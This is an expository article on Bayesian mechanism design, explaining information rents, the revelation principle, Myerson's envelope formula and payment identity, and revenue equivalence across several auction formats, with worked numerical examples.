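# Information rents in Bayesian mechanism design: how the chance of winning fixes the payments that make people report truthfully

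## Private information, mechanisms and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a goal and works back to a set of rules. An auctioneer who wants a high price, or a ministry that wants a cheap supplier, has to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. In Bayesian mechanism design, everyone holds probabilistic beliefs about what they cannot see. The simplest problem in the field has one seller, one object and a few possible buyers. Each buyer knows the most they would pay for the object, but the seller doesn't know these amounts.

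If the seller knew these values, it could offer the object to the buyer with the highest value at a price just below that value. Without that knowledge, the seller has to ask, and the answer affects the price. Suppose the seller promises to sell to a single buyer at whatever value the buyer reports. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, noted that a buyer who is sure to get the object for any positive bid would never admit to more than an infinitesimal value. To earn more, the seller must make the chance of getting the object depend on the report, by refusing some sales or by letting buyers compete. Even then, buyers with high values usually keep part of the gain, which economists call an information rent.

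A mediator with no stake in the price runs into the same problem. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $20 or $100, with all four combinations equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends trade at the price halfway between them. If the buyer reports honestly, a seller with value $0 who tells the truth expects a profit of $30, since the price is $10 half the time and $50 the other half. By claiming $80, that seller would sell only to the $100 buyer, at $90, and expect $45.

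### Types and beliefs

A buyer's *type*, v, is their private information, which here is the most they would pay. Types lie between a lowest value a and a highest value b. The *distribution* F describes beliefs about a buyer's type before the buyer reveals anything, and F(v) is the probability that the type is v or less. The *density* f is the slope of F, so the probability that the type lies in a short interval of length d around v is roughly f(v) times d. Myerson assumes that f is continuous and positive from a to b, so there are no gaps in the range of possible types.

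Myerson distinguishes two reasons why a value might be private. With a painting, other people may not know how much a buyer enjoys looking at it, or the buyer may have special information about its quality, such as whether it is an old master or a copy. Learning a rival's value gives a buyer reason to revise their own only in the second case, where a rival's low value may be bad news about the painting. The basic theory covers only the first case, which economists call *private values*.

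### From a full rule to one buyer's view

A mechanism is any set of rules that turns people's actions into an outcome, such as an auction with shouted or sealed bids. In a *direct mechanism*, each buyer privately reports a type at the same time as the others. The rules then set each buyer's payment and chance of getting the object. Buyers can lie about their types, and a losing buyer may still have to pay.

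With two buyers, the rule for buyer 1 consists of two functions of both reports. Buyer 1 gets the object with probability q₁(v₁, v₂) and pays t₁(v₁, v₂), so buyer 1's payoff is v₁q₁ − t₁. This payoff is *quasi-linear*, which means that each unit of money paid lowers it by one unit, whether or not buyer 1 gets the object. Buyer 1 is also *risk neutral*, which means that buyer 1 cares only about the average payoff.

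Buyer 1 has to choose a report while knowing v₁ and not v₂. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, distinguishes the ex ante stage, before anyone knows their type, from the interim stage, when each participant knows only their own, and the ex post stage, when everyone has acted. The temptation to lie belongs to the interim stage, so the useful quantities are averages over the types the buyer cannot see:

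Q₁(v₁) = ∫ q₁(v₁, v₂) f(v₂) dv₂

T₁(v₁) = ∫ t₁(v₁, v₂) f(v₂) dv₂

Q is the *interim allocation rule* and T is the *interim payment*. With more buyers, we average over the types of all the other buyers. When the buyers are alike, we can drop the subscripts.

Take two buyers whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], so that F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, and give the object to the higher report. (Ties have probability zero.) The full rule is a jump: q₁ is 1 when v₁ is above v₂ and 0 when it is below. Averaging smooths the jump out. A buyer of type v wins exactly when the other's value is below v, which happens with probability v, so

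Q(v) = v.

The full rule still matters alongside the averages, because the limit of one object applies to each pair of reports. Two identical buyers cannot both have Q(v) = 1 at every type, because averaged over types, each can win with probability at most one half. Q(v) = v reaches this limit, since its average over [0, 1] is one half.

Because types are independent, a buyer of type v who reports r faces the same distribution of rivals' types as an honest buyer of type r. The liar therefore wins with probability Q(r), pays T(r) on average, and has an expected payoff of vQ(r) − T(r). If types were correlated, a buyer of type v would hold different beliefs about the rivals than a buyer of type r, and Q(r) would no longer be the liar's chance of winning, as Hartline points out.

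### Taking part and telling the truth

A seller cannot force anyone to bid, and a buyer who stays away gets nothing and pays nothing. Buyers already know their values when they decide whether to bid, so *individual rationality* requires every type to expect a payoff of at least zero from bidding: vQ(v) − T(v) ≥ 0 for all v.

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires that each buyer expects to do at least as well by reporting truthfully as by any lie, given that the others report truthfully:

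vQ(v) − T(v) ≥ vQ(r) − T(r) for every true type v and every report r.

Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, truth only has to be the best report on average over the others' types. The stricter *dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* requires truth to be the best report whatever the others report.

The example of two buyers with uniformly distributed values shows how much the payments matter. The higher report wins under both payment rules, but the winner pays their own report under one and half of it under the other. The table gives the expected gain under each rule for a buyer whose true value is 0.8, when the other buyer reports truthfully.

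| Report | Chance of winning | Gain if winner pays the report | Gain if winner pays half the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

Suppose a buyer with value v who reports r wins with probability r. If the winner pays their full report, reporting truthfully gains the buyer nothing, and their best report is v/2. If the winner pays half their report, the interim expected payment is T(r) = r × r/2 = r²/2, and the buyer's expected gain is vr − r²/2. This gain is largest at r = v for every v, so the mechanism is incentive compatible. A truthful buyer expects to gain v²/2, which is never negative, so it is also individually rational.

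This mechanism does not meet the dominant-strategy condition. If the buyer with value 0.8 learned that the rival had reported 0.2, a report of 0.21 would still win and would cost about 0.1 instead of 0.4. Myerson makes a similar point about a repaired version of the $0-or-$80 trading plan, where honesty is an equilibrium only because the two traders talk to the mediator separately. A seller who heard the buyer's report first could gain by lying. A mechanism that is only Bayesian incentive compatible may therefore need to keep reports confidential.

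### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* is that, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and which produces the same outcome. An equilibrium here is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each participant has a plan that specifies what they will do for each type they might be, and nobody expects to gain by changing their own plan while the others keep to theirs. We can therefore consider only direct mechanisms, even though a seller could run an auction in rounds, charge for entry, or invent some other game. Without the principle, a search through all possible mechanisms would look hopeless because, as Myerson observed in 1981, there is no limit to the size or complexity of the games a seller might devise.

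The half-price rule in the table is an example. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Hartline shows that, with two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. If the rival bids half their value, a bid of x wins whenever the rival's value is below 2x, which has probability 2x. A buyer with value v then has an expected gain of (v − x) × 2x, which is largest at x = v/2. Suppose instead that buyers report their values and the seller enters half of each report as a bid in the same auction. The buyer with the higher report wins and pays half of that report.

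The general argument goes the same way:

1. Fix a mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which a participant of type v uses the strategy s(v).
2. Build a direct mechanism that collects reported types, works out s for each report, plays those strategies in the original mechanism and carries out the result.
3. Suppose some type v gained by reporting r when the others were honest. Reporting r amounts to playing s(r) in the original mechanism, against the others' usual strategies.
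4. Then type v could have gained by playing s(r) there too, which contradicts the assumption that s was an equilibrium.

As Myerson put it, anyone who gained by lying to the seller could already have gained by "lying to himself". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of this revelation principle in 1973, and several researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. A researcher can find the best direct mechanism, which is a well-defined mathematical task, and then look for a more familiar institution with the same outcome. This does not require believing that people in real markets trade by reporting their private information to a mediator.

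The revelation principle guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Yet with two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], Hartline also finds an equilibrium in which one buyer always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The first buyer wins and pays nothing, while the second could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to them.

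*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that truthful direct mechanisms do as well as all others in every finite environment if and only if the designer values each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The result still holds if one considers only environments with private values and independent types. A designer who gives some weight to worse equilibria will, in some environment, do strictly better with an indirect mechanism. Whitmeyer's simplest construction has two participants with two types each, who care only that both are honest or both lie, so both lying is also an equilibrium. Adding a third message can remove that equilibrium if the third message beats every lie and the truth beats the third message. A direct mechanism can't include this extra message because it has exactly one report for each type.

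Whitmeyer also shows that unrestricted payments nearly remove this problem. With finitely many independent types, private values and quasi-linear payoffs, the designer can come as close as desired to the profit from any equilibrium in which every type is willing to take part, using a direct mechanism whose *only* equilibrium is truthful. The designer adds side payments that average zero for each report when the others are truthful, and that prevent any other pattern of reporting from being an equilibrium. The revelation principle is therefore reliable for selling an object for money, even if the designer is pessimistic about which equilibrium will be played. A designer who cannot use payments freely has no such guarantee.

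### The standing assumptions

The standard results on rents and payments rest on five assumptions.

- Types are one-dimensional: a single number holds everything that is private about a participant. One benefit is that the gap between the two kinds of incentive compatibility closes. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, considers settings with finitely many independent types and shows that, when types affect the valuation of prizes only through a single number, every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart. The counterpart gives each type the same expected payoff and generates the same expected total surplus. Once there are at least three types and three prizes, this can fail.
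- Types are independent, so a buyer's own value carries no information about the others'. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) calls this setting analytically useful but rare in practice, and inappropriate for any object whose resale value is important.
- Participants are risk neutral. A one-in-two chance of gaining 1 is worth exactly 0.5 to them. If they disliked risk, T(v) would not be enough to describe what they pay, because the spread of the payments would matter along with the average.
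- There is a common prior: the seller and all the buyers hold the same beliefs F about types, and everyone knows this. The revelation principle itself leans on the assumption. In the paper on that principle, Whitmeyer shows that if the designer knows only a set of possible priors, and at least two participants have private information, then a direct mechanism that collects types alone can fall short of an indirect one, even for an optimistic designer.
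- Payments are in cash. A payment of 10 costs every buyer 10, whatever their type. A share of future profits or a royalty has no such fixed cost, since its worth depends on who wins the object and what they make of it.

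## How truthful reporting forces the designer to leave a rent

Under the half-price rule, a truthful buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2. The *information rent* of type v is the gain that a truthful buyer of that type expects:

U(v) = vQ(v) − T(v).

Hermalin (2014), in *Uncertainty and Imperfect Information in Markets*, describes an information rent as surplus that an uninformed party must leave to an informed one to induce them to reveal what they know. A useful test is whether the buyer's gain would disappear if the seller learned the buyer's type.

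If the object is worth nothing to the seller, serving type v with probability Q(v) creates an expected surplus of vQ(v), of which the seller gets T(v) and the buyer keeps the rent U(v). Under the half-price rule, a buyer with value 0.8 wins with probability 0.8, which creates an expected surplus of 0.64, and the buyer keeps 0.32 of it.

The rent is also an average over outcomes that the buyer cannot yet predict. Under the half-price rule, a buyer with value 0.8 makes a profit of either 0.4 or 0. In a second-price auction, the same buyer's profit can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on the rival's value. The average profit, the rent, is 0.32 in both cases.

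Economists also use "rent" for other gains. A sole supplier earns a rent from market power because buyers have no other source, and would earn it even if everyone knew all costs and values. An information rent can go to the weaker side of the market. In Hermalin's basic model, for example, the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer still keeps some of the surplus.

Information rents also differ from rewards for hidden effort. Hermalin contrasts a buyer who already knows their willingness to pay with an insured person who takes precautions that the insurer cannot observe. Any gain the insurer leaves the insured person is meant to encourage care, whereas the information rent rewards nothing the buyer does, since the buyer had the value before meeting the seller.

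### One buyer with two possible values

Suppose a single buyer values an object at either 10 or 16. The seller gives the object to the low type with probability q and charges that type 10q on average, so the low type gains nothing. The high type can claim to be the low type and get the same terms, for an expected gain of 16q − 10q = 6q. To get an honest report, the seller must leave the high type a rent of at least 6q.

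With q = 1/2, the seller can offer a choice between a one-in-two chance of the object for 5 and certain delivery for 13. The high type gains 3 from either offer, so the seller can charge slightly less than 13 to break the tie. If the seller raises q to 1, both types get the object for certain and pay 10, and the high type gains 6.

The high type's chance of getting the object stayed at 1, but their rent doubled because the seller gave the low type a better chance, which made posing as the low type more attractive. Raising q therefore earns the seller more from low types and less from high types, so the best q depends on how common each type is. For any given q, though, the minimum rent is 6q regardless of how common each type is.

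The 6 is the difference between the two values. If the values were 10 and 11, the minimum rent would be only q, although the high type would still value the object at more than 10.

The high type can claim the rent only because the seller cannot check the report. Hermalin distinguishes *soft* information, which people can lie about, from *hard* information, such as a mechanic's receipts, which people can hide but not falsify. If a buyer with the low value could prove it, the seller could charge 10 to anyone with proof and 16 to everyone else. The high type would have no proof and so would keep no rent.

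The seller could also leave the high type a rent larger than 6q. But if certain delivery cost less than 10, the low type would pose as the high type. The high type's price can therefore be anything from 10 to 16 − 6q, which puts the rent between 6q and 6. With two types, incentive compatibility limits the rent to a range but doesn't determine its exact value.

Adding a type in the middle narrows the range of rents consistent with truthful reporting. Suppose the values are 10, 13 and 16, and the seller serves these types with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 1, leaving the lowest type no rent.

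- The middle type can pose as the lowest and gain 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.
- The highest type can pose as the middle one. This yields the 0.6 that the middle type gets, plus 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 because the object is worth 3 more to them, for a total of 2.4. Posing as the lowest type would yield only 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.
- Going the other way, the middle type's rent can be at most 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, or the lowest type would pose as the middle one. The highest type's rent can exceed the middle type's by at most 3 × 1 = 3.

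The highest type's rent is therefore between 2.4 and 4.8. Without the middle type, the range would have been 1.2 to 6, twice as wide. Rents accumulate from the lowest type up, because each type's rent must be at least the rent of the type below it plus the difference between their values times the lower type's chance of winning.

### The derivation for a continuous range of types

Take two types v and w, with v above w, and let x(v) and x(w) be their chances of winning. A type's rent is its value times its chance of winning, minus its expected payment. If v reports w, it wins as often and pays as much as w does, so it gets w's rent plus (v − w)x(w). Truthful reporting therefore requires v's rent to exceed w's by at least (v − w)x(w). By the same reasoning, w has no reason to report v only if the difference is at most (v − w)x(v). If types fill a whole interval from a to b, the range for the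 difference between the rents of b and a shrinks to a single number, the integral of x from a to b.

1. Suppose type v claims to be w. The liar wins with probability Q(w) and pays T(w), exactly as an honest w would, but values each chance of winning by v − w more. The lie therefore yields U(w) + (v − w)Q(w). Honesty must be at least as good, so U(v) ≥ U(w) + (v − w)Q(w).
2. Suppose type w claims to be v. The same reasoning gives U(w) ≥ U(v) − (v − w)Q(v).
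3. Together, these two constraints bracket the difference between the rents:

(v − w)Q(w) ≤ U(v) − U(w) ≤ (v − w)Q(v).

4. Divide by v − w. The average rate at which the rent rises between w and v is at least Q(w) and at most Q(v). (It follows that Q(w) cannot exceed Q(v), so the chance of winning never falls as the type rises.)
5. Let w approach v. Unless Q jumps at v, Q(w) approaches Q(v), and the slope of U at v must be Q(v).
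6. Add up the slopes from the lowest type to v:

U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds.

The rent of type v is the rent of the lowest type plus the integral of the chance of winning over all the types in between. Myerson proved this *envelope formula* in 1981 as part of his Lemma 2.

We can check the bracket against the earlier table for a buyer with value 0.8. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the half-price rule gives Q(v) = v and U(v) = v²/2, so U(0.8) − U(0.6) = 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. This lies between the bracket's lower bound of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and its upper bound of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the table, a buyer with value 0.8 who reported 0.6 gained 0.30, which is U(0.6) plus the lower bound of 0.12.

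Step 6 needs some care because Q may have jumps, and a function whose slope is known at almost every point can still jump at the others. Myerson's proof avoids this problem by cutting the interval from a to v into equal steps, applying the bracket to each step and adding the results. The middle terms add up to U(v) − U(a). The two outer sums differ by one step's width times Q(v) − Q(a), which shrinks to zero as the steps get narrower, even if Q has jumps. The table shows this for Q(v) = v and a buyer with value 0.8, when the lowest type's rent is zero.

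| Number of steps from 0 to 0.8 | Lowest possible rent | Highest possible rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.316 | 0.324 |

The two columns meet at 0.32.

The argument requires that there be no gaps between types. If every value lay either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, incentive compatibility would only imply that U(2) exceeds U(1) by an amount between Q(1) and Q(2), as in the two-type example. The argument also uses independence, since step 1 assumes that a type v who reports w wins as often as a true type w. The distribution F does not appear in the formula and matters only through the rivals' types, which help determine Q.

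Myerson's lemma also holds slightly beyond private values. A buyer's valuation can change when they learn a rival's type, as long as the change is an added amount that depends only on the rival's type. For example, a painting might be worth 5 more to the other bidders if one bidder has a good opinion of it. When type v poses as w, these additions are the same as they would be for a real w, so the liar's advantage is still (v − w) times the chance of winning, and the bracket is unchanged.

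### The rent as an area, and why U is convex

If we plot the chance of winning against type, type v's rent exceeds the lowest type's rent by the area under the curve to the left of v.

The simplest case is a fixed price. Suppose a seller charges 0.5 to a single buyer whose value is between 0 and 1. Then Q is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and a buyer with value 0.9 has a rent of 0.4, the value minus the price. If the seller cuts the price to 0.4, buyers with values between 0.4 and 0.5 start to buy. This adds 0.1 to the area under Q to the left of 0.9, and therefore to the rent of the buyer with value 0.9, who was already certain to get the object. The newly served buyers play the same role as the low type in the two-type example.

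A buyer of type v who reports r expects a payoff of vQ(r) − T(r). For a fixed report r, this is a straight line in v with slope Q(r). Since no lie does better than the truth, an honest buyer's payoff U(v) equals the value of the highest of these lines at v. The graph of U is therefore the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which makes it *convex*, meaning that its slope never falls as v increases.

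Suppose that buyers of any value can choose among the offers from the two-type example: no chance of winning for no payment, a one-in-two chance for 5, and certain delivery for 13. A buyer with value v gets a payoff of 0, v/2 − 5 or v − 13 from these offers. The upper edge of the three payoff lines is flat up to a value of 10, rises with slope 1/2 from 10 to 16, and rises with slope 1 after that. On each stretch, the slope is the chance of winning that the buyer picks. The edge has corners at 10 and 16, where two offers tie.

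*Preliminary notes on auction design* (2008) states this point in terms of convex analysis. Step 1's inequality means that a line with slope Q(w), drawn through the graph of U at w, never rises above the graph. Such a slope is called a *subgradient*. Where U is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary slope. At a corner there is a range of subgradients, and Q may take any value in that range, so different tie-breaking rules can give the corner type different chances of winning but the same rent. The notes call the equality of Q and the slope the *local* incentive constraints, which concern small lies, and the convexity of U the *global* ones, which concern lies of any size.

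Convexity also means that a buyer benefits from knowing their own value more precisely. For example, a buyer might face the half-price rule and a truthful uniform rival, with the object equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 to them. If they learn which before bidding, their expected rent is (0.02 + 0.32)/2 = 0.17. If they are risk-neutral and have to bid without learning this, they act like a type 0.5 and expect only 0.125.

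### Why adjusting the report adds almost nothing

In the envelope formula, the slope of U depends only on the chance of winning at the original report. This holds even though a buyer with a slightly higher value could make a different report, which would change both their chance of winning and their payment.

Under the half-price rule, a buyer with value 0.8 expects 0.32. A buyer with value 0.81 could also report 0.8. They would win just as often and pay just as much, but each win would be worth 0.01 more, so they would expect 0.32 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.328. If they report 0.81 instead, they expect 0.81²/2 = 0.32805. The higher value alone adds 0.008, while choosing the best report adds only 0.00005. A buyer with value 0.9 expects 0.40 from reporting 0.8 and 0.405 from the best report, so a gap in values ten times as large makes the gain from adjusting the report a hundred times as large. For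 small differences in value, this gain becomes negligible because the original report was already the best one for a nearly identical buyer, and small changes around the best report barely affect the expected payoff.

The textbook proof follows this reasoning by splitting the change in the buyer's payoff into a direct effect, from the higher value with the report held fixed, and an indirect effect, from the change in the report. At the best report, the indirect effect is zero to first order. But this requires the payoff to vary smoothly with the report, and it doesn't in a shop with a fixed price. There, a buyer who reports a value below 0.5 gets nothing, and one who reports a value above 0.5 gets the object for certain. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, points out that Myerson's revenue-maximising auction also has a jump, so the textbook conditions exclude the best-known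 mechanism in the field.

### What Milgrom and Segal added

Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the smoothness was unnecessary. In their setting, a person picks x from a set X to maximize the payoff f(x, t), where t is a parameter such as the person's type. X can be any set, even one whose elements are not numbers and have no notion of closeness. Let V(t) be the highest payoff available to type t, and let x* be a best choice for that type. At any t where V has a slope, the slope equals the rate at which f(x*, t) changes with t when x* is held fixed.

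If x* is type t's best choice, the curve f(x*, ·) gives what each type would get from x*. No type can get more from x* than from their own best choice, which gives them V, so this curve never rises above V. It touches V at t, and two curves that touch without crossing have the same slope at that point if both have a slope there. The argument doesn't involve moving from one choice to a neighbouring one.

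To get the integral formula as well, we need to know that V is *absolutely continuous*, which means that V equals its starting value plus the running total of its slope. Sinander sets out the conditions that Milgrom and Segal use for this:

- For each fixed choice x, the payoff f(x, t) is absolutely continuous in t. (For the formula, it must also have a slope in t everywhere.)
- There is a single function ℓ(t), with a finite integral, such that the slope of f(x, t) in t is never larger than ℓ(t) in absolute value, whatever the choice x.

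When these conditions hold and a best choice exists for each type, V(t) equals V(0) plus the integral from 0 to t of the slopes at the best choices. *Non-parametric Revenue Optimization for Generalized Second Price Auctions* (2015) reproduces the proof that V is absolutely continuous in an appendix. The proof uses the fact that V cannot change between two types by more than the largest change in the payoff of any single choice, which the common bound ℓ limits.

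A made-up example shows why the bound has to cover all choices at once. Let x be any number above 0 and up to 1, and let f(x, t) = 2xt/(x² + t²) for t between 0 and 1. For each x this is a smooth function of t. At t = 0 every choice yields 0, so V(0) = 0. For any t above 0 the best choice is x = t, which yields 1. The slope of f in t at that choice is zero, so the formula implies that V stays at 0, but V jumps to 1. The formula fails because the curves for small x rise more and more steeply near t = 0, and no single ℓ with a finite integral bounds all their slopes.

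This cannot happen in the auction problem. The payoff from a report r is vQ(r) − T(r), a straight line in v. Its slope Q(r) is a probability, between 0 and 1, so ℓ = 1 works for every report and every mechanism. X can be any set, so it can contain complete bidding plans for an auction with several rounds or an entry fee. The envelope formula therefore applies to the equilibrium payoffs of such an auction, with Q(v) as the equilibrium chance of winning, and we don't have to convert the auction into a direct mechanism first. Milgrom (2012), in *The Envelope Theorem and Payoff Equivalence*, credits early work by Myerson and Holmström, from 1979, with setting the pattern that analyses of mechanisms now largely follow.

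The more general version covers payoffs that are not proportional to the type. If a buyer of type v values an outcome y, such as a quantity of electricity, at h(y, v) and pays in money, the buyer's rent grows with v at the rate ∂h/∂v, evaluated at the outcome that type v chooses. For a single object, h is v times the chance of winning, so the rate is that chance, Q(v).

Optimal choice implies the formula, but the converse is false. In Sinander's example, a person of type t chooses x between 0 and 1 and gets xt. In auction terms, the seller gives away whatever chance of winning the buyer asks for, so every type above 0 should ask for 1. If every type instead asks for 0, the formula still holds, because every rent and every accumulated chance of winning is 0. The formula only rules out gains from copying other types, and here there are none because all types choose the same thing. Sinander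 proves that, under a condition slightly weaker than Milgrom and Segal's, the formula holds exactly when payoffs are absolutely continuous and choices satisfy a form of local optimality, which concerns only small imitations of neighbouring types.

### Why the lowest type gets nothing

The envelope formula leaves only the rent U(a) of the lowest type undetermined. If the seller raises the expected payment T by the same amount c for every type, every report becomes worse by c, so truth is still the best report. Each buyer's rent falls by c, and the seller gains that amount.

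The seller can keep lowering every type's rent equally until some type would rather stay away. Since Q is never negative, the rent never falls as the type rises, so the lowest type's rent is the first to reach zero. The participation constraints therefore reduce to U(a) ≥ 0, and a seller who wants as much revenue as possible sets U(a) = 0. Paying each of two uniform bidders 0.05 to take part would leave their incentives unchanged but raise each bidder's rent from v²/2 to 0.05 + v²/2.

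This argument assumes that staying out is worth zero to every type. If buyers with high values had better alternatives, a type other than the lowest might be the first to leave.

### The rent with two uniform bidders

For two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1], and an object that goes to the higher value, Q(v) = v and the lowest type is 0. Setting U(0) = 0, the rent is the area of a triangle with base v and height v:

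U(v) = ∫₀ᵛ s ds = v²/2.

The rent v²/2 matches the gain under the half-price rule. Before a bidder learns their type, their expected rent is the average of v²/2 over [0, 1], which is 1/6, so the two bidders together expect 1/3. The winner's expected value for the object is the average of the higher of two uniform values, which is 2/3. The bidders therefore keep half of the surplus on average.

Rents fall as the number of bidders grows. With n bidders, a bidder of type v wins only if all n − 1 rivals have lower values, so Q(v) = vⁿ⁻¹. Brown University's *The Envelope Theorem* (2025) derives the resulting rent, U(v) = vⁿ/n. Each bidder's expected rent is therefore 1/(n(n + 1)), and the total is 1/(n + 1).

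| Bidders | Rent of a bidder with value 0.8 | Total expected rent | Total expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

The surplus grows with the number of bidders because the highest of more values tends to be higher. The rent shrinks because each added rival lowers the chance of winning at every type below 1, which reduces the area under the curve. With n bidders, the bidders together keep 1/n of the surplus, so ten bidders keep a tenth of it.

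## From the rent to the payment

A buyer's expected payment is the part of the surplus that the buyer doesn't keep. The definition of the rent, U(v) = vQ(v) − T(v), and the envelope formula, U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds, are two expressions for the same quantity. Setting them equal and solving for T gives the *payment identity*:

T(v) = vQ(v) − U(a) − ∫ₐᵛ Q(s) ds.

Once the seller has decided who gets the object, the only term on the right-hand side left to choose is U(a), the rent of the lowest type. Choosing U(a) fixes what each type pays on average, but the seller can still decide whether losers pay and how much the payment varies with the rivals' reports.

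Suppose types start at 0 and the lowest type gets no rent. On the graph of Q against the type, the rent of type v is the area under the curve from 0 to v, and vQ(v) is the area of the rectangle with width v and height Q(v). The payment is the part of this rectangle above the curve. With a fixed price of 0.5 and a buyer whose value is 0.9, the rectangle has area 0.9 and the part above the curve has area 0.5.

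### The price of each extra chance of winning

Integration by parts turns the identity into a second form, which is often easier to interpret:

T(v) = T(a) + ∫ₐᵛ s dQ(s).

Here dQ(s) is the small increase in the chance of winning from type s to the type just above it. Type v pays for every increase up to v, at a price of s per unit of probability for the increase at s.

To see why the price is s, take two types w and v, with v above w. If w doesn't want v's deal, the extra chance of winning must cost at least w per unit, and if v doesn't want w's deal, it must cost at most v per unit:

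w[Q(v) − Q(w)] ≤ T(v) − T(w) ≤ v[Q(v) − Q(w)].

As the two types move together, the limits close in on a single price.

The menu from the earlier two-type example sold a one-in-two chance for 5 and certain delivery for 13. Buyers start taking the half chance at a value of 10, so it costs 10 × 0.5 = 5. They start taking the other half at 16, so it costs another 16 × 0.5 = 8, for a total of 13. Each half is worth 10 to a buyer with value 20, who saves 5 on the first and 2 on the second, for a rent of 7.

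Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, derived the formula from the bidder's choice of bid. They let a bidder with value v bid as if the value were x, and looked for the best x. At the best choice, the extra expected payment from bidding slightly higher must equal the value of the extra chance of winning, so T′(v) = vQ′(v). Integrating from the lowest type that bids gives the formula. As they pointed out, the derivation doesn't use the equilibrium bids.

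### Five auctions with the same expected payment

With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], and an object that goes to the higher value, Q(v) = v. If a bidder with value 0 pays nothing, then

T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ s ds = v²/2.

The average of v²/2 over [0, 1] is 1/6, so the seller expects 1/3 from the two bidders together. This equals the expected surplus of 2/3 minus the 1/3 that the bidders keep as rent.

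We can check this in three familiar auctions:

- In a second-price auction, a bidder with value v bids v and wins with probability v. When they win, the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to v, so the average price is v/2.
- In a first-price auction, the same bidder bids v/2, wins with probability v and pays the bid.
- In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder gets the object but everyone pays their bid. The equilibrium bid is v²/2. A bidder who bids r²/2 wins with probability r and expects vr − r²/2, which is largest at r = v.

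Riley and Samuelson added two stranger designs. In one, the "sad loser" auction, the highest bidder gets the object and keeps their money, while the loser forfeits their bid. This auction has an equilibrium even though winning is free however high the bid. A bidder with value v must pay v²/2 on average and loses with probability 1 − v, so they bid v²/(2(1 − v)), which grows without limit as v approaches 1.

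In their "Santa Claus" auction, the seller pays every bidder a sum that depends on the bid, and the highest bidder then buys the object at their own bid. With two uniform bidders the gift for a bid of b is b²/2, and truthful bidding is an equilibrium. The gift equals the rent, so the auction carries out the payment identity literally: it charges the full value and hands back U(v). (Riley and Samuelson also discouraged low-value buyers from bidding in both designs. The versions here leave that out.)

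The table shows what a bidder with value 0.8, who wins with probability 0.8, pays in each auction.

| Auction | Bid | Payment after a win | Payment after a loss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.80 | 0.40 on average | 0 | 0.32 |
| First-price | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| All-pay | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sad loser | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Santa Claus | 0.80 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

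The identity also makes it easy to find equilibrium bids. In a first-price auction, the expected payment is the bid times the chance of winning, so the bid must be T(v)/Q(v). With n bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], Q(v) = vⁿ⁻¹ and T(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ/n, so each bidder bids (n − 1)/n of their value. With ten bidders, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.72. This derivation assumes that bidders with higher values bid more, so we have to check that the resulting bids rise with value, as they do here.

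### Revenue equivalence

The best-known consequence is the *revenue equivalence theorem*. If each type has the same chance of winning in two auctions, and the lowest type gets the same rent in both, then the seller's expected revenue is also the same in both.

Vickrey (1961) found a special case in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* by comparing the ordinary ascending auction with the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder in a Dutch auction only chooses the price at which to accept, so the auction is equivalent to a first-price sealed-bid auction. For n bidders with uniformly distributed values, Vickrey showed that each bids (n − 1)/n of their value in the Dutch auction, and that both auctions give the same average price.

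Two papers from 1981 explained why the averages agree. Riley and Samuelson allowed any distribution of values that is the same for every bidder. They considered all auctions in which the highest bid wins, the rules treat everyone alike, and bidders use a common strategy that rises with their value. They showed that any two of these auctions earn the same on average if the same types find it worthwhile to bid. Myerson, working independently, dropped the symmetry and showed that the allocation rule and the rents of the lowest types completely determine the seller's expected profit. He pointed out that Vickrey's result follows as a corollary.

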